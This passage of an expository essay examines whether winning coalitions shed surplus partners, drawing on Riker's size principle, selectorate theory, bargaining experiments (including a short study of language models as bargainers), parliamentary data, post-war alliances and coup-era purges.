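Short-sighted officers look only at the shares. Officer 3 would get more with 4 than with 5, and 4 would get more with 3 than with 5, so they agree to remove 5. Their combined power of 7 is the smallest that can win, so this is the coalition Riker would predict. Officer 4 then removes 3 and keeps everything, so officer 3's share, which had risen from 25 to 43 per cent, falls to zero.

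If officer 3 can think one step ahead, he refuses to join 4 against 5, because only 5 can help him against 4. For the same reason, he refuses to join 5 against 4, and 4 refuses to join 5 against 3. The stronger officer in each pair would gladly go ahead, but he needs the help of the weaker one, who would be the next victim. All three officers therefore stay, though none is loyal to the others and any two could do without the third.

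The outcome changes if 3, 4 and 5 are the seats of three parties in a parliament of 12, where seven seats are a majority. Parties 3 and 4 can form a government without party 5, but party 5 keeps its seats, so a majority is still seven. Party 4 might then like to govern alone, but it has only four seats and still needs party 3. Party 3 can therefore join in excluding party 5 without making itself unnecessary, so the minimum coalition that would be fatal for the officer benefits the party. Party 4 may still replace party 3 with party 5, but party 3 would then go into opposition with its seats intact.

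Riker's theory is about bodies of the second kind. As Damiani explains, he assumed that no decision would be so bad for the losers that they would rather leave the body than accept it, and a purge plainly violates that assumption. The junta also lacks an outside enforcer, which coalition theory usually takes for granted. Humphreys (2008), in *Coalitions*, defines a coalition as a group whose members have made an agreement that somebody outside the group enforces. If an outsider could guarantee 3's safety after the purge, 3 and 4 would both gain by removing 5. The surplus member is therefore safe in this example because the officers cannot make binding promises. Legislators who trade votes need an extra member for the same reason.

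The protection is easily lost. If officer 3's power rose to 4, he and the other officer with 4 could remove officer 5, and neither could then remove the other, so officer 3 would no longer need officer 5. The protection also depends on the officers judging one another's strength correctly and looking far enough ahead. An officer who trusts a stronger friend to spare him will join the purge, so a coalition can shrink because its members were mistaken about what would happen next.

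### Partners who enlarge the prize

Most of these arguments take the size of the prize as fixed. A winner has a more obvious reason to keep partners whose work increases the prize, but Riker's zero-sum condition rules this case out.

Assuming that a coalition divides its prize equally makes partners worth keeping look rarer than they are. Suppose three members share a prize of 100, and a fourth would raise it to 120. With equal shares, adding him reduces each member's share from 33 to 30. But if he would accept 10, because he would get even less elsewhere, the other three divide 110 and receive almost 37 each. A coalition that can divide its prize unequally should keep anyone who adds more to the prize than he takes, even if he lowers the average share.

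Suppose one partner in a coalition of four adds 20 every year and receives 10. The other three have a reason to exploit him, and perhaps to expel him at the right moment. Once he has done this year's work, they can keep his 10 by expelling him before they pay him. They then lose 10 in every later year, the difference between what he would have added and what they would have paid. Ignoring any preference for having money sooner, they gain only if they expected to need him for less than one more year. In his report on Riker's manuscript, Shubik similarly argued that the zero-sum description fits only a limited part of a political relationship whose length may be unknown. People who are dividing the gains from one victory may also expect to need one another to win again.

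Parties that care about policy as well as ministries can take in a surplus partner with similar policy aims and lose little besides the posts it receives. Crombez's review of earlier theories includes two versions of this idea. The political scientist Robert Axelrod expected coalitions to consist of neighbours on the political spectrum, so two large parties might take in a small one that stands between them even if they already have a majority. G. Bingham Powell thought that a party forced to govern with a distant partner might also invite the parties in between, to pull the government's policy back towards its own. These extra partners may be worth more to the leading party than the ministries they take.

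### A small paid coalition and a large pool of replacements

Selectorate theory relies centrally on the difference between goods that are used up when shared and goods that are not. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out the theory for democracies, autocracies and monarchies. The *selectorate* is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The leader needs the support of a winning coalition within the selectorate, and the country's institutions determine how large that coalition must be.

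A leader can spend money on private goods, which only members of the coalition receive, or on public goods, which benefit everyone. Suppose the leader has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. Members of a coalition of ten would rather divide the money, because each would get $100, but in a coalition of a hundred each would get only $10, so they would rather have the public good. The two choices are equally good for a coalition of 50.

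Leaders who depend on few people tend to reward them privately and have no reason to reward anyone else. They do benefit from a large selectorate, the pool of people who could take a coalition member's place. A challenger must win over some of the leader's supporters, but he cannot promise them a permanent place in his own coalition. In the model, he learns which members of the selectorate have most affinity with him only after taking power, and then rebuilds his coalition around them. If he needs 10 people from a selectorate of 100, someone who helped him into power has only a one-in-ten chance of being among them.

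A simplified version of the model shows how much this saves the leader. It has no public goods, a new $1,000 arrives in every round, and a member values each round at 90 per cent of the one before, so all later rounds together are worth nine times the present one. The challenger can offer each of ten deserters $100 in the first round. After that, a deserter collects the normal payment only if he is still in the coalition.

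| Size of the selectorate | A deserter's chance of keeping a place | Payment that keeps each member loyal | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $100 | $0 |
| 20 | 50% | $18 | $818 |
| 100 | 10% | $11 | $890 |

In the last row, a deserter gains $89 at once but has a nine-in-ten chance of losing $11 in every later round, which cancels the gain. In the first row, he risks nothing because the challenger has nobody to replace him with, so the leader has to match the whole offer. The other 90 people in the larger selectorate receive nothing, but they are useful to the leader because any of them could replace one of the ten.

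This supports Riker on who receives private goods, because the leader gives them to only as many people as the institutions require. A ruling party with millions of members can look oversized, but it can look like a minimum winning coalition if one counts only the people who share in the spoils. The model leaves out the reasons a leader might give private goods to more people than he needs. It assumes that all members of the selectorate have equal weight and that the leader knows how each of them feels about him, so he need not worry about one member growing too strong or about an unexpected absence.

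Selectorate theory also predicts a form of shedding that counting members would not reveal, because the coalition stays the same size. Once a challenger has won, he no longer needs the particular people who deserted to him, and he replaces those with whom he has less affinity. With a selectorate of 100 and a coalition of ten, nine out of ten early supporters can expect to lose their places.

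## Do experiments and parliaments produce coalitions of minimum size?

Researchers can come close to Riker's conditions in a laboratory, where they can fix the prize, the number of votes and what everybody knows. In a classic experiment that W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff published in 1957, three players of unequal strength could form alliances, and the two weaker players often allied against the strongest.

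If the three players have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, any two can beat the third. All three pairs are minimum winning coalitions by number of players, but the pair with strengths 3 and 2 is the smallest by total strength. An alliance of the two weaker players therefore fits the size principle if size is measured by strength. It also fits the simpler idea that people avoid a strong partner because they expect him to demand more. Games like this are better evidence of which partner people choose than of how many they want.

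### Dividing a sum by majority vote

Later experimenters mostly used a game that David Baron and John Ferejohn described in 1989. A randomly chosen committee member proposes how to divide a sum of money. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise, the sum usually shrinks and a proposer is again chosen at random.

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, had groups of five students divide $25 in this way, with the sum shrinking by a fifth after each failed proposal. A purely selfish voter should accept $4, because a failure leaves $20 for five people with equal prospects, or an expected $4 each. The proposer needs two votes besides his own, so he should pay two people $4 each, keep $17 and give the other two nothing. A third partner would cost him another $4 for a vote he doesn't need.

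The students formed smaller coalitions as they gained experience. In the first two of 15 rounds, most proposals were close to an equal split, and only 11 per cent left two people with $2 or less between them. In the last two rounds, 73 per cent did. However, no coalition removed a member after it had formed. Every round was a new game in which the students had new identity numbers, so they could not tell whom they had worked with before.

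Those figures come from sessions with a closed rule, under which the committee votes on a proposal as it stands. In other sessions, which used an open rule, a second member, chosen at random, could either send the proposal to a vote or propose a rival division. The results in these sessions were very different.

| Who receives a real share (last five rounds) | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
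| Three of the five | 65% | 4% |
| Four of the five | 4% | 44% |
| All five, at least $4 each | 29% | 40% |

A proposer who pays only two of the other four has an even chance that the second member picked will be someone he left out, who will certainly propose something else. Paying a third person cuts that chance to a quarter, and paying everybody removes it. Baron and Ferejohn's model still predicts a bare majority at these settings, because the extra votes should cost more than the protection is worth. But the students asked for so little for themselves that they hardly gained from leaving people out. Under the open rule, proposers who paid everybody earned $6.14 on average, and those who left out one person earned $6.12. Frechette and colleagues calculated that leaving out two people would have earned a proposer about $5.03, given what such proposers asked for.

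This is good evidence that people will pay for a surplus partner to protect against a counteroffer. But the game ends once the vote passes, so nobody can observe whether the proposer would then have taken the money back.

The division of the money departs further from the model than the number of partners does. In the closed-rule divisions that passed, the proposer kept $8.30 on average and the best-paid partner received $6.62. Voters rejected every offer below $4 and accepted nearly every offer of $5 (an equal fifth of the sum) or more. Whether two other people got nothing had no clear effect on their votes.

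Frechette and colleagues then ran a longer version with 25 rounds, in which one player was a graduate student following a script that called for greedier proposals. By the last three rounds, 78 per cent of proposals gave money to only a bare majority, and most of these gave the other two players nothing. Proposers were now asking for about $12. Whenever the planted player proposed $15 for herself and $5 for each of two partners, the proposal passed, yet none of the other players ever proposed that split. Learning that two votes are unnecessary is easier than finding the least that the two needed partners will accept, and a proposer who offers them too little can lose the vote.

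### Bidding for a place

Unlike politicians, the students in these sessions could not talk before they voted. Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, let members of five-person groups send each other any messages, in public or in private, before the proposer made an offer. Baranski and Kagel (2015), in *Communication in legislative bargaining*, ran a three-person version with $30 to divide, in which the proposer could talk privately with each of the other two. In both experiments, talking changed the proposer's share substantially but had little effect on the size of the coalition, which was already near the minimum.

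| Experiment (closed rule, late rounds) | Players | Talk | Divisions that pay only a bare majority | Proposer's share of the sum | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frechette and colleagues | 5 | No | 65% | 36–40% | 68% |
| Agranov and Tergiman | 5 | No | 78% | 44% | 68% |
| Agranov and Tergiman | 5 | Yes | 90% | 58% | 68% |
| Baranski and Kagel | 3 | No | 76% | 49% | 67% |
| Baranski and Kagel | 3 | Yes | 81% | 63% | 67% |

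Talk helped proposers because voters used their messages to bid for a place in the coalition. One asked for 50 of the 250 tokens, and another offered to vote yes for 40. By the end, fewer than 5 per cent of the voters were appealing to fairness in any one round, although Agranov and Tergiman had expected that talk might make people more generous, as it does when only two people bargain. Practice did not have the same effect as talk, since proposers in a group that played 30 rounds in silence did no better than those in groups that played 15.

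Baranski and Kagel's transcripts contain the most direct laboratory evidence about surplus partners. In the first round, voters asked the proposer to give the other voter nothing in half the cases. In the second round they did so in 88 per cent, and the figure stayed near that level afterwards. They usually explained that this would leave more money to share with the proposer. So the demand to exclude the surplus voter came largely from the partner who hoped to stay, not only from the proposer. Proposers were wary of voters who promised to accept very little, with some reason, since those voters were more likely to vote no afterwards.

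Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, pooled the data from every majority-rule experiment on the Baron-Ferejohn game up to 2018. Minimum winning coalitions were the most common outcome, and both experience and communication moved behaviour closer to the model's predictions. They also found that after a proposal fails, players retaliate against the person who made it and those who supported it, which the standard solution of the game leaves out. A proposer who expects retaliation has a reason to be less greedy, because someone he leaves out may make the next proposal.

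### When it is hard to tell who is weak

In most of these games the voters are interchangeable. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave three players different *disagreement payoffs* (what each gets if bargaining breaks down) and varied the number of rounds from one to three. With several rounds, it becomes difficult to work out which partner would accept a smaller share.

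Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol must divide a dollar by majority vote. They make proposals in that order, and if all three fail, they receive 20, 30 and 40 cents respectively. In the last round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents, because Bob's would cost 30, and keep 80. Bob can anticipate this in the second round. Carol's vote would cost him the 80 cents she expects if his proposal fails, but Alice's would cost only 20, so he would pay Alice 20, keep 80 and give Carol nothing. Carol will therefore get nothing if the first proposal fails, so Alice can buy her vote for next to nothing and keep almost the whole dollar. Carol is the cheapest partner for Alice even though she would receive the most if all three proposals failed.

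In one-round games, which require no reasoning about later rounds, 86 per cent of proposals by students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) paid only one partner. In these proposals, that partner was always the weak one, and the proposer kept 77 per cent on average. At the University of California, Irvine, where students have lower average scores in mathematics, 68 per cent of proposals paid only one partner. In three-round games with a clearly weak partner, 77 per cent of Caltech proposals still paid only one partner, but a quarter of those paid the wrong person. Caltech proposers who chose the weak partner kept little more than half. The Irvine students could no longer identify the weak partner.

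The Caltech students were unsure what a partner's vote was worth, so most of them paid one partner more, as Damiani thought a poorly informed bloc could do. Only a minority included everybody. Their uncertainty differed from that of Riker's 101 players, who didn't know who would join.

People with no power do badly in such games even when they take part. Agranov and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Werner Güth and Eric van Damme in which one of two responders could veto the proposer's division and the other could not affect it. The proposer paid the responder with the veto and gave the other very little.

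The voting rule also affects coalition size. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) reports that three-person committees that decide by majority mostly form minimum winning coalitions, while those that need unanimity include everybody and take longer to agree. Under majority rule people bargain privately over the price of a vote, and under unanimity they talk publicly about equality and fairness. The survey does not suggest that different kinds of people joined the two sorts of committee, so members seem to have discussed fairness mainly when they needed everyone's vote.

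### Bargaining without a proposer

All these games give one person the sole right to make an offer, and under the closed rule the players left out cannot respond before the vote. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found many more oversized coalitions in a game without a proposer. Three players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points on a shared screen, and any two could reach an agreement by choosing the same division and holding it for ten seconds. All three players joined in 57.8 per cent of some 6,600 agreements.

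The ten seconds probably matter because, if two players settle on 6 points each, the third has time to offer one of them 7, which can start the bidding among equals that Shepsle described. Players who dislike risk may then prefer an equal split among all three, which gives each of them 4 points for certain. Godazgar and colleagues did not set out to test this, and their groups stayed together for ten rounds, so players may also have included the third person to avoid revenge later. Either way, the high rates of minimum winning coalitions in the other experiments seem to depend partly on the proposer's privilege, which is not part of Riker's theory.

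Laboratory experiments support the size principle fairly well when experienced people control an offer and divide a fixed sum, since they usually pay only the partners they need. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether winners later remove surplus partners. In the Baron-Ferejohn experiments, the coalition lasts only for the vote, and the person left out loses a few dollars and starts the next round as an equal. No one has to break a promise to a partner who has already helped them win.

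### Language models as players

Researchers have only recently begun to put AI systems into such games. Most work on language models and strategy has used two players, and *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) calls the analysis of coalitions among many agents "conspicuously absent" from the literature. However, a small study, *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, November 2026), had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a plan from a fixed menu of eight, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

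Twelve of the games involved a conflict of interest, and in each, exactly one plan would have left all three groups better off than the fallback. Ali played each game under majority rule and under unanimity, with two versions of the messages between representatives, which gave 24 votes under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 plans passed, and every one left at least one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two plans passed, and both benefited all three groups.

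The majority-rule results appear to fit the size principle. Two representatives were enough to win, and they gained at the expense of a third whom they could have included. However, the unanimity results are evidence that the models were not working out how many partners they needed. The proposer needed all three votes under that rule, but in 22 of 24 cases it did not offer the one plan that all three had reason to accept.

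Ali examined this failure with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 60 new games that required unanimity. In one game, the fallback was worth 41 to the proposer's group and 42 to each of the others. The proposer chose a plan worth 77 to its own group, 33 to the second and 71 to the third. The second representative voted no, so the proposer's group got only 41. Another plan on the same menu, worth 57, 47 and 50, would have left every group better off than the fallback. Only six of the 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone, although two of the four plans on each menu would have done so and choosing at random would have picked one of them half the time. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31.

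So the proposers tended to choose a plan that was very good for their own group, whether or not it could pass without the vote of the partner it hurt. Under majority rule, this would produce minimum winning coalitions even if the proposers didn't understand the advantage of forming them. The study is also narrow, because one model filled all three seats in every game, the payoffs were known, and each representative was prompted to maximise its own group's payoff. Neither model was among the strongest by late 2026, so the errors under unanimity may not persist in better ones. Each game ended with one vote, so the agents had no chance to turn against a partner afterwards.

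Godazgar and colleagues' experiment tested how people treat a partner they believe to be an AI. The 2,234 participants were told that some opponents were AI, although every player was human. In groups where only some players were labelled AI, those players took part in 83.5 per cent of final agreements and the others in 88.2 per cent. The AI-labelled players also earned about 18 per cent less per round, mostly because they got worse terms within agreements. Exclusion accounted for only 29 per cent of the gap. The gap appeared whether the AI was described as independent or as acting for a human, with little sign that the second description reduced it. People seem somewhat readier to leave out an AI than a person, at least when it brings nothing special to the deal. The experiment cannot show how an AI would treat people.

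### Governments

Governments are a better place than laboratories to look for coalitions dropping surplus partners, because a governing coalition keeps working together after it wins. But it is harder to say which governments count as winning coalitions, since many lack a majority. In a 1990 study of parliamentary democracies, Kaare Strøm put minority governments at about a third of those formed since the Second World War. These governments seem to contradict a literal reading of the size principle because their parties hold too few seats for a majority, rather than more than they need.

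Damgaard dealt with this problem in Denmark, where minority governments held office for about half of the years from 1901 to 1968. He noticed that some of them had a regular understanding with a party outside the cabinet, which supplied the votes to keep them in power and usually received policy concessions in return. He counted such a government and its support party as one winning coalition. To check that the alliances were real, he measured how far parties diverged in final votes on government bills and found that the supposed partners voted very much alike.

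Apart from two special cases with overwhelming majorities, every Danish winning coalition after 1906 was minimal in terms of parties. But only four had exactly the number of seats they needed, and the rest had between one and nine to spare. In most cases, no smaller majority was possible among the parties willing to govern together. An exception was 1968, when the Social Democrats and the Radicals could have formed a smaller majority than the one that took office.

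This pattern is strong, but it depends partly on Damgaard's definitions. He left out small parties that nobody would accept as partners. He also left out minority governments without regular support, since they were not winning coalitions. Those governments had to bargain for votes bill by bill, and he saw them as strong evidence that politicians want things besides winning. His evidence also comes only from Denmark, while Volden and Carrubba used data from 24 countries and linked oversized cabinets to bargains that are hard to maintain.

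We can't dismiss those cabinets by assuming that the extra parties receive nothing. Gamson's law, a rule of thumb, holds that coalition partners share the rewards in proportion to the votes they contribute. Frechette and colleagues note a consensus among cross-country studies that governments divide ministries more evenly, relative to seats, than Baron and Ferejohn's model implies. If a surplus party receives anything close to its proportional share, the other parties give up posts to keep it.

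Counts of cabinets by size cannot show whether the winners later push out a surplus party, because an oversized cabinet that loses a member becomes a smaller cabinet in the data, whatever the reason for the departure. Answering that question requires following particular governments. Damgaard's two special cases are useful here because both began with far more support than they needed.

The first was the Reform Party, which held about two-thirds of the seats in the lower house between 1901 and 1905. Around 1904 and 1905 its leadership expelled a group of members, who later formed the Radicals, a party with its own programme. The remaining members made up the smallest possible majority. This is shedding in the strict sense, and it stopped at the size Riker's theory predicts. But Damgaard asserted that the leaders meant to reduce their coalition without presenting historical evidence of that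 intention. A quarrel over policy could explain the break equally well, and the leaders may have stopped at the minimum because they would have lost power by expelling more members.

The second was the series of all-party governments that ruled Denmark under German occupation from 1940. A new all-party government took office after the liberation in May 1945 and lasted barely half a year. Its ministers described it as a debating society. A Liberal minority government replaced it, with support from the Conservatives and the Radicals, and the three parties together had exactly a minimal majority. The timing fits Riker's remark about quarrels after outside pressure eases. It is weaker evidence that some parties forced others out, since the parties disagreed on practically every major issue and might all have been glad to leave.

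### Votes on laws

Parliaments vote far more often on laws than on governments, and the size principle predicts votes on laws poorly. Hardin found in 1976 that roll calls in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violate the principle. The winning side usually has many more votes than it needs.

The standard reply is that passing a law is not a zero-sum game. If a bill repairs a bridge that everyone uses, an extra vote in favour takes nothing from its existing supporters. Even when a bill hands out money, more people can vote for it than share in the benefits. Some may vote yes because their constituents like the bill, or because it will pass anyway and they see no point in opposing it, and these votes don't reduce the winners' shares.

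Denmark offers some support for this reply. Its parties formed governments without surplus parties, but the same parties passed most government bills unanimously or by broad agreement. Damgaard suggested that many of the bills were technical and aroused little controversy. He also cited the idea that politicians may want a large majority to spread the responsibility for a decision. A law can satisfy several parties at once, whereas ministries are scarce and each goes to only one party.

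But the reply creates a problem for Riker, who had defended applying the zero-sum condition to votes on the grounds that they produce clear winners and losers. If one can dismiss any lopsided vote as not really zero-sum, no vote can count against the principle. A fair test would have to identify the zero-sum votes from what the bill does before looking at the size of the majority.

Others have asked a weaker question, whether majorities are at least smaller than one would expect. The Finnish political scientist Laakso, in *Rikerin voittavan koalition suuruuden periaate ja sen soveltaminen Suomen eduskunnan äänestyskäyttäytymiseen*, examined 450 votes in the Finnish parliament between 1964 and 1966, 150 under each of three governments. For each line-up of parties he worked out how many votes the winners would have had to spare if every member had attended and followed the party majority, and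 compared this with the real surplus. The two commonest line-ups under the first two governments, those of Reino Lehto and Johannes Virolainen, were these:

| Winning side | Government | Number of votes | Expected surplus | Average real surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All non-socialist parties | Lehto | 49 | 12 | 10.7 |
| All non-socialist parties | Virolainen | 71 | 12 | 11.0 |
| The same parties and the Social Democrats | Lehto | 33 | 50 | 35.7 |
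| The same parties and the Social Democrats | Virolainen | 21 | 50 | 37.5 |

The winners almost always had more votes than they needed, which contradicts the simple version of the principle. But the surplus was usually smaller than expected from the parties' strengths, and Laakso interpreted this as a tendency towards the minimum. Most of the exceptions came from line-ups that occurred only once or a few times.

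Ordinary absence could produce much of this tendency without anyone trying to make the coalition smaller. In a full chamber of 200, a surplus of 12 means 113 votes against 87. If one member in ten stays away on each side, about 102 face 78 and the surplus falls to 10.7, the same as the figure under Lehto. Absence is a less likely explanation for the larger coalitions, because more than a quarter of the members on both sides would have to be missing. Perhaps members of a huge majority feel free to stay at home or to vote as they please. That would fit Riker's view that surplus votes are worth little to the winners, but the members would be leaving by their own choice, and they could return for the next vote.

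If surplus votes were worth a lot, parties with larger majorities should get more done. Aref and Neal (2020) tested this in *Detecting coalitions by optimally partitioning signed networks of political collaboration*, using data on the US Congress from 1979 to 2016. They divided each chamber into two opposing camps, based on which members sponsored unusually many or unusually few bills together, and treated the larger camp as the one in control. The size of the majority party's lead did not explain changes in the proportion of bills that became law. Bills were more likely to become law when a larger share of the controlling camp belonged to a single party, but only in the House.

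Joint sponsorship is only an indirect sign of a coalition, and these camps were not dividing a prize. Still, the result suggests that a House majority gains more from agreement among its members than from greater numbers. A leader who believed this would have a reason to let dissenters go even if he didn't have to give them ministries or money to keep them.

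## What happens to allies after a war, a revolution or a coup is won?

Violent seizures of power offer the most direct evidence about the removal of surplus partners, because the people who decide a partner's fate are often those he helped into power. A few historical episodes also allow Riker's own test, which concerns leaders who know they have more support than they need.

### Riker's own cases

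Riker's main example begins after the War of 1812, when the Federalist Party virtually disappeared. Damiani recounts that the Democratic-Republican Party included nearly everyone in American politics from 1816 to 1828. In Riker's account, it broke into factions that could block each other but could not govern, so Andrew Jackson led "a relatively valueless coalition" when he became president in 1829. Jackson expelled some of its members and confronted those who opposed him. Riker thought these quarrels were the crucial events in the revival of the two-party system, though historians had treated some of them as trivial or embarrassing.

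The delay fits Riker's principle poorly, because the party was oversized for more than a decade before Jackson shrank it. If nobody controlled the party in those years, as Riker could answer, then it was not really a winning coalition with surplus members, and its history cannot test what the leaders of such coalitions do.

Jackson also had a more personal reason to turn on members of his own party, some of whom had kept him out of the presidency in 1825. No candidate had won a majority in the electoral college, so the House of Representatives chose the president, with one vote for each of the 24 states. Riker counted nine states for John Quincy Adams, seven for Jackson and four for William Crawford. Henry Clay was no longer a candidate but could deliver another four. Adams could reach the required 13 with either Crawford or Clay. Jackson needed both, so he would have had to split the rewards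 three ways, while Adams could split them two ways. Clay joined Adams and became secretary of state, and Crawford got nothing. The winning coalition was exactly the minimum size, but the episode shows how a coalition forms and is no evidence about whether winners later drop their partners.

Riker gave two more American examples. After the Whig Party collapsed in the 1850s, the Democrats, left without a strong opponent, split into factions while the Republicans rose. At the end of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, the Republicans were also dominant and divided.

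Riker chose all these cases from periods in which a nearly all-inclusive coalition had become smaller, so they cannot show how often leaders cut an overgrown coalition. If ten parties had grown too large and only three of them had then shrunk, someone who looked only for shrinking parties would find three confirmations and no failures. A fair test would list coalitions whose leaders knew they had more support than they needed, and count how many of those leaders tried to reduce it. Riker's cases are still evidence that a leader may gain by cutting an overgrown coalition.

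### Allies after a war

Riker thought that a total war could make a coalition oversized without adding a member. The coalition that fights the war is probably just large enough to win it, but if it destroys the enemy, it becomes a coalition of everybody left. Riker expected the victors to keep the zero-sum habits of wartime for a while and to start quarrelling among themselves. He looked at the peace settlements after the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars and concluded that such coalitions "do not long survive victory".

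In *Victims of Success*, a report for a NATO research fellowship, Davis examined Riker's three cases and two others. He was mainly testing balance-of-power theory, which holds that states combine against whoever threatens to dominate them and also predicts that victorious allies will turn on each other. Davis looked for allies who began to align against one another, or who could not agree on the spoils because each feared the other would gain more.

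| Defeated country | Main victors | What the victors did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1814–15 | Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia | Renewed their alliance in 1815 and admitted France in 1818 |
| Russia, 1855–56 | Britain and France, with Austria's diplomatic support | Signed a separate treaty to guarantee the peace |
| Denmark, 1864 | Prussia, Austria | Divided the conquered duchies in 1865 and went to war with each other in 1866 |
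| Germany, 1918 | Britain, France, United States | Britain and France quarrelled over reparations but signed the Locarno Pact with Germany in 1925 |
| Germany, 1945 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Divided Germany and formed hostile blocs |

Davis found clear evidence of former allies aligning against each other only after 1945. He did not count the war between Prussia and Austria as a quarrel over spoils, because they had divided the duchies and were fighting over who would unify Germany.

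Davis's verdict depends partly on how long after the victory one looks. France and Austria guaranteed the peace together in 1856 and fought each other over Italy in 1859. Davis accepts that alliances decay over years or decades, but he rejects the reply that a predicted quarrel was merely late unless a theory explains the delay. Riker's theory has the same problem, because it does not predict how soon the winners should fall out.

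A better defence of Riker is that his argument applies only when the enemy is really gone. France kept the borders it had in 1790 and remained a great power. In the 1920s Britain and France still regarded Germany as the main threat to Europe, even though it was temporarily weak. In both cases, the victors therefore still had someone to combine against. In 1945 the Allies removed Germany as a military power altogether, and their alliance broke up.

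But there are other explanations for the break of 1945. Davis thinks Stalin's insistence on communist governments in eastern Europe was decisive, and he doubts that a democratic Soviet Union would have fallen out with its allies. The break also differed from the laboratory games in which the two weaker players combine against the strongest, because Churchill wanted Britain to stay with the United States, the strongest of the three. Damiani notes that Richard Fagen, who reviewed Riker's book favourably in 1963, thought the zero-sum condition suited legislatures better than international politics.

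*Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, a 2021 article co-written by the political scientist Scott Wolford, covers 26 coalitions that won wars after 1815. In 12 of them, at least two members later went to war with each other. The article attributes the difference between durable and fragile coalitions to changes in the members' relative power and to the threat from the defeated side.

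A hypothetical example shows how both might work. Victors A and B each hold half of spoils worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting the other. They are equally strong, so each could expect only 40 from a war and prefers to keep 50. But suppose A is growing and would have an 80 per cent chance of winning next year. A could then expect 70 from a war and would settle for nothing less, which would leave B with at most 30. B does better by fighting now, when it can expect 40. A would gladly promise to keep accepting 50, but nobody could enforce the promise.

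Now suppose the defeated country is strong enough to take back half of the spoils if the victors fight. A war next year would then be worth only 30 to A (80 per cent of the remaining 50, less the cost of 10). The threat from the common enemy makes A prefer to keep its 50, so B can believe A's promise and has no reason to attack first.

The record of 12 in 26 counts against the expectation that victors will be grateful to each other, although it would mean more beside the rate at which countries that had never won a war together later fought each other. It also supports Riker less than it first appears to. Riker's victors would drop a partner because they could manage without him, but in the example B attacks because A is becoming too strong.

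In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), Fotini Christia argued that armed groups in civil wars with many sides want to win, but with partners who will leave them a large share of power. Nobody can enforce a promise to share power after victory, so a weak group has reason to fear an ally that could discard it. Groups therefore change sides as the balance of strength changes, even when this separates them from people of the same religion or ethnicity. In Afghanistan, one of Christia's main cases along with Bosnia, groups that had fought the communist government fought one another for Kabul after that government fell in 1992.

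Christia's argument is close to Riker's, but it concerns how groups choose partners during a war more than how they remove them afterwards. If weak groups avoid strong allies for fear of being discarded, many of the alliances in which the stronger side could most easily have dropped its partner never form.

### When can a new dictator purge his allies?

A dictator who has just seized power depends on officers who have shown that they can remove a ruler. He has good reason to get rid of them, but they may overthrow him first if they expect it. In Uganda, President Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Sharif dismissed General Musharraf, and the army arrested Sharif within 17 hours.

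Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, asked how some leaders avoid this fate. Sudduth argued that leaders purge when the danger of a coup is temporarily low, because that is when they can. Many scholars had expected them to purge when the danger is high and the need is greatest.

The argument uses a two-period model. Suppose a coup has a 10 per cent chance of success today but would have a 30 per cent chance next year. The leader can dismiss enough officers to cut next year's chance to 10 per cent. The officers would do no better by rebelling now than by waiting, so they tolerate the purge. If he tried to cut the chance to 5 per cent, they would rebel at once. He can therefore take away only the strength they expected to regain. If their chance is 30 per cent today and will fall to 10 per cent anyway, they do better to rebel immediately, and a purge gains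 him nothing.

The leader profits from a purge because he has to pay the officers enough to keep them from rebelling, and officers who are less likely to succeed need less. Suppose the prize is 100 and a coup would destroy 20 of it, leaving 80 for the winner. Officers with a 30 per cent chance of success must receive 24 to stay loyal, while officers with a 10 per cent chance need only 8. A purge that reduces their chance from 30 to 10 per cent therefore saves the leader 16, and is worthwhile if it costs him less than that.

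Sudduth thought that a successful coup creates such an opportunity. It proves that people strong enough to remove the last ruler support the new one, so few officers want to join a plot against him. After a few years, the coup is no longer good evidence of whom the officers support, so plotting becomes easier.

To test this, Sudduth collected reports of military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. There was a purge in 320 of the 3,200 leader-years (a leader-year is one year of one leader's rule). Leaders who had come to power by coup were at first less likely than other leaders to be overthrown in a coup, but this advantage disappeared after about three years. For about six years, they were also more likely to purge officers. Other leaders purged least just after taking office, when their risk of a coup was greatest.

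Most of these purges did not target officers for their ties to the previous regime. When Sudduth excluded those that did, 303 of the 320 leader-years remained and the pattern was the same. This measures only indirectly how often leaders turned on their own supporters, because an officer without ties to the old regime may not have helped in the coup. Some leaders clearly did turn on their supporters. A few months after Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969, he dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, later led a coup against him, but other officers refused to join, and the regime executed el Atta and the other leaders.

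Sudduth also compared each leader's estimated risk of a coup with the usual risk in that country. When the risk was unusually low, leaders purged more often and removed officers of higher rank.

Researchers disagree about whether a new ruler is safe after a coup. John Londregan and Keith Poole found in 1990 that a successful coup makes another more likely for up to six years, as Goldring and Matthews (2023) note in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*. This finding and Sudduth's could both be true, because Sudduth compared leaders who came to power in different ways, and a country that has just had a coup may be dangerous for any leader. But the disagreement matters because Sudduth's explanation depends on the new ruler being temporarily safe.

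### Whom do the winners remove?

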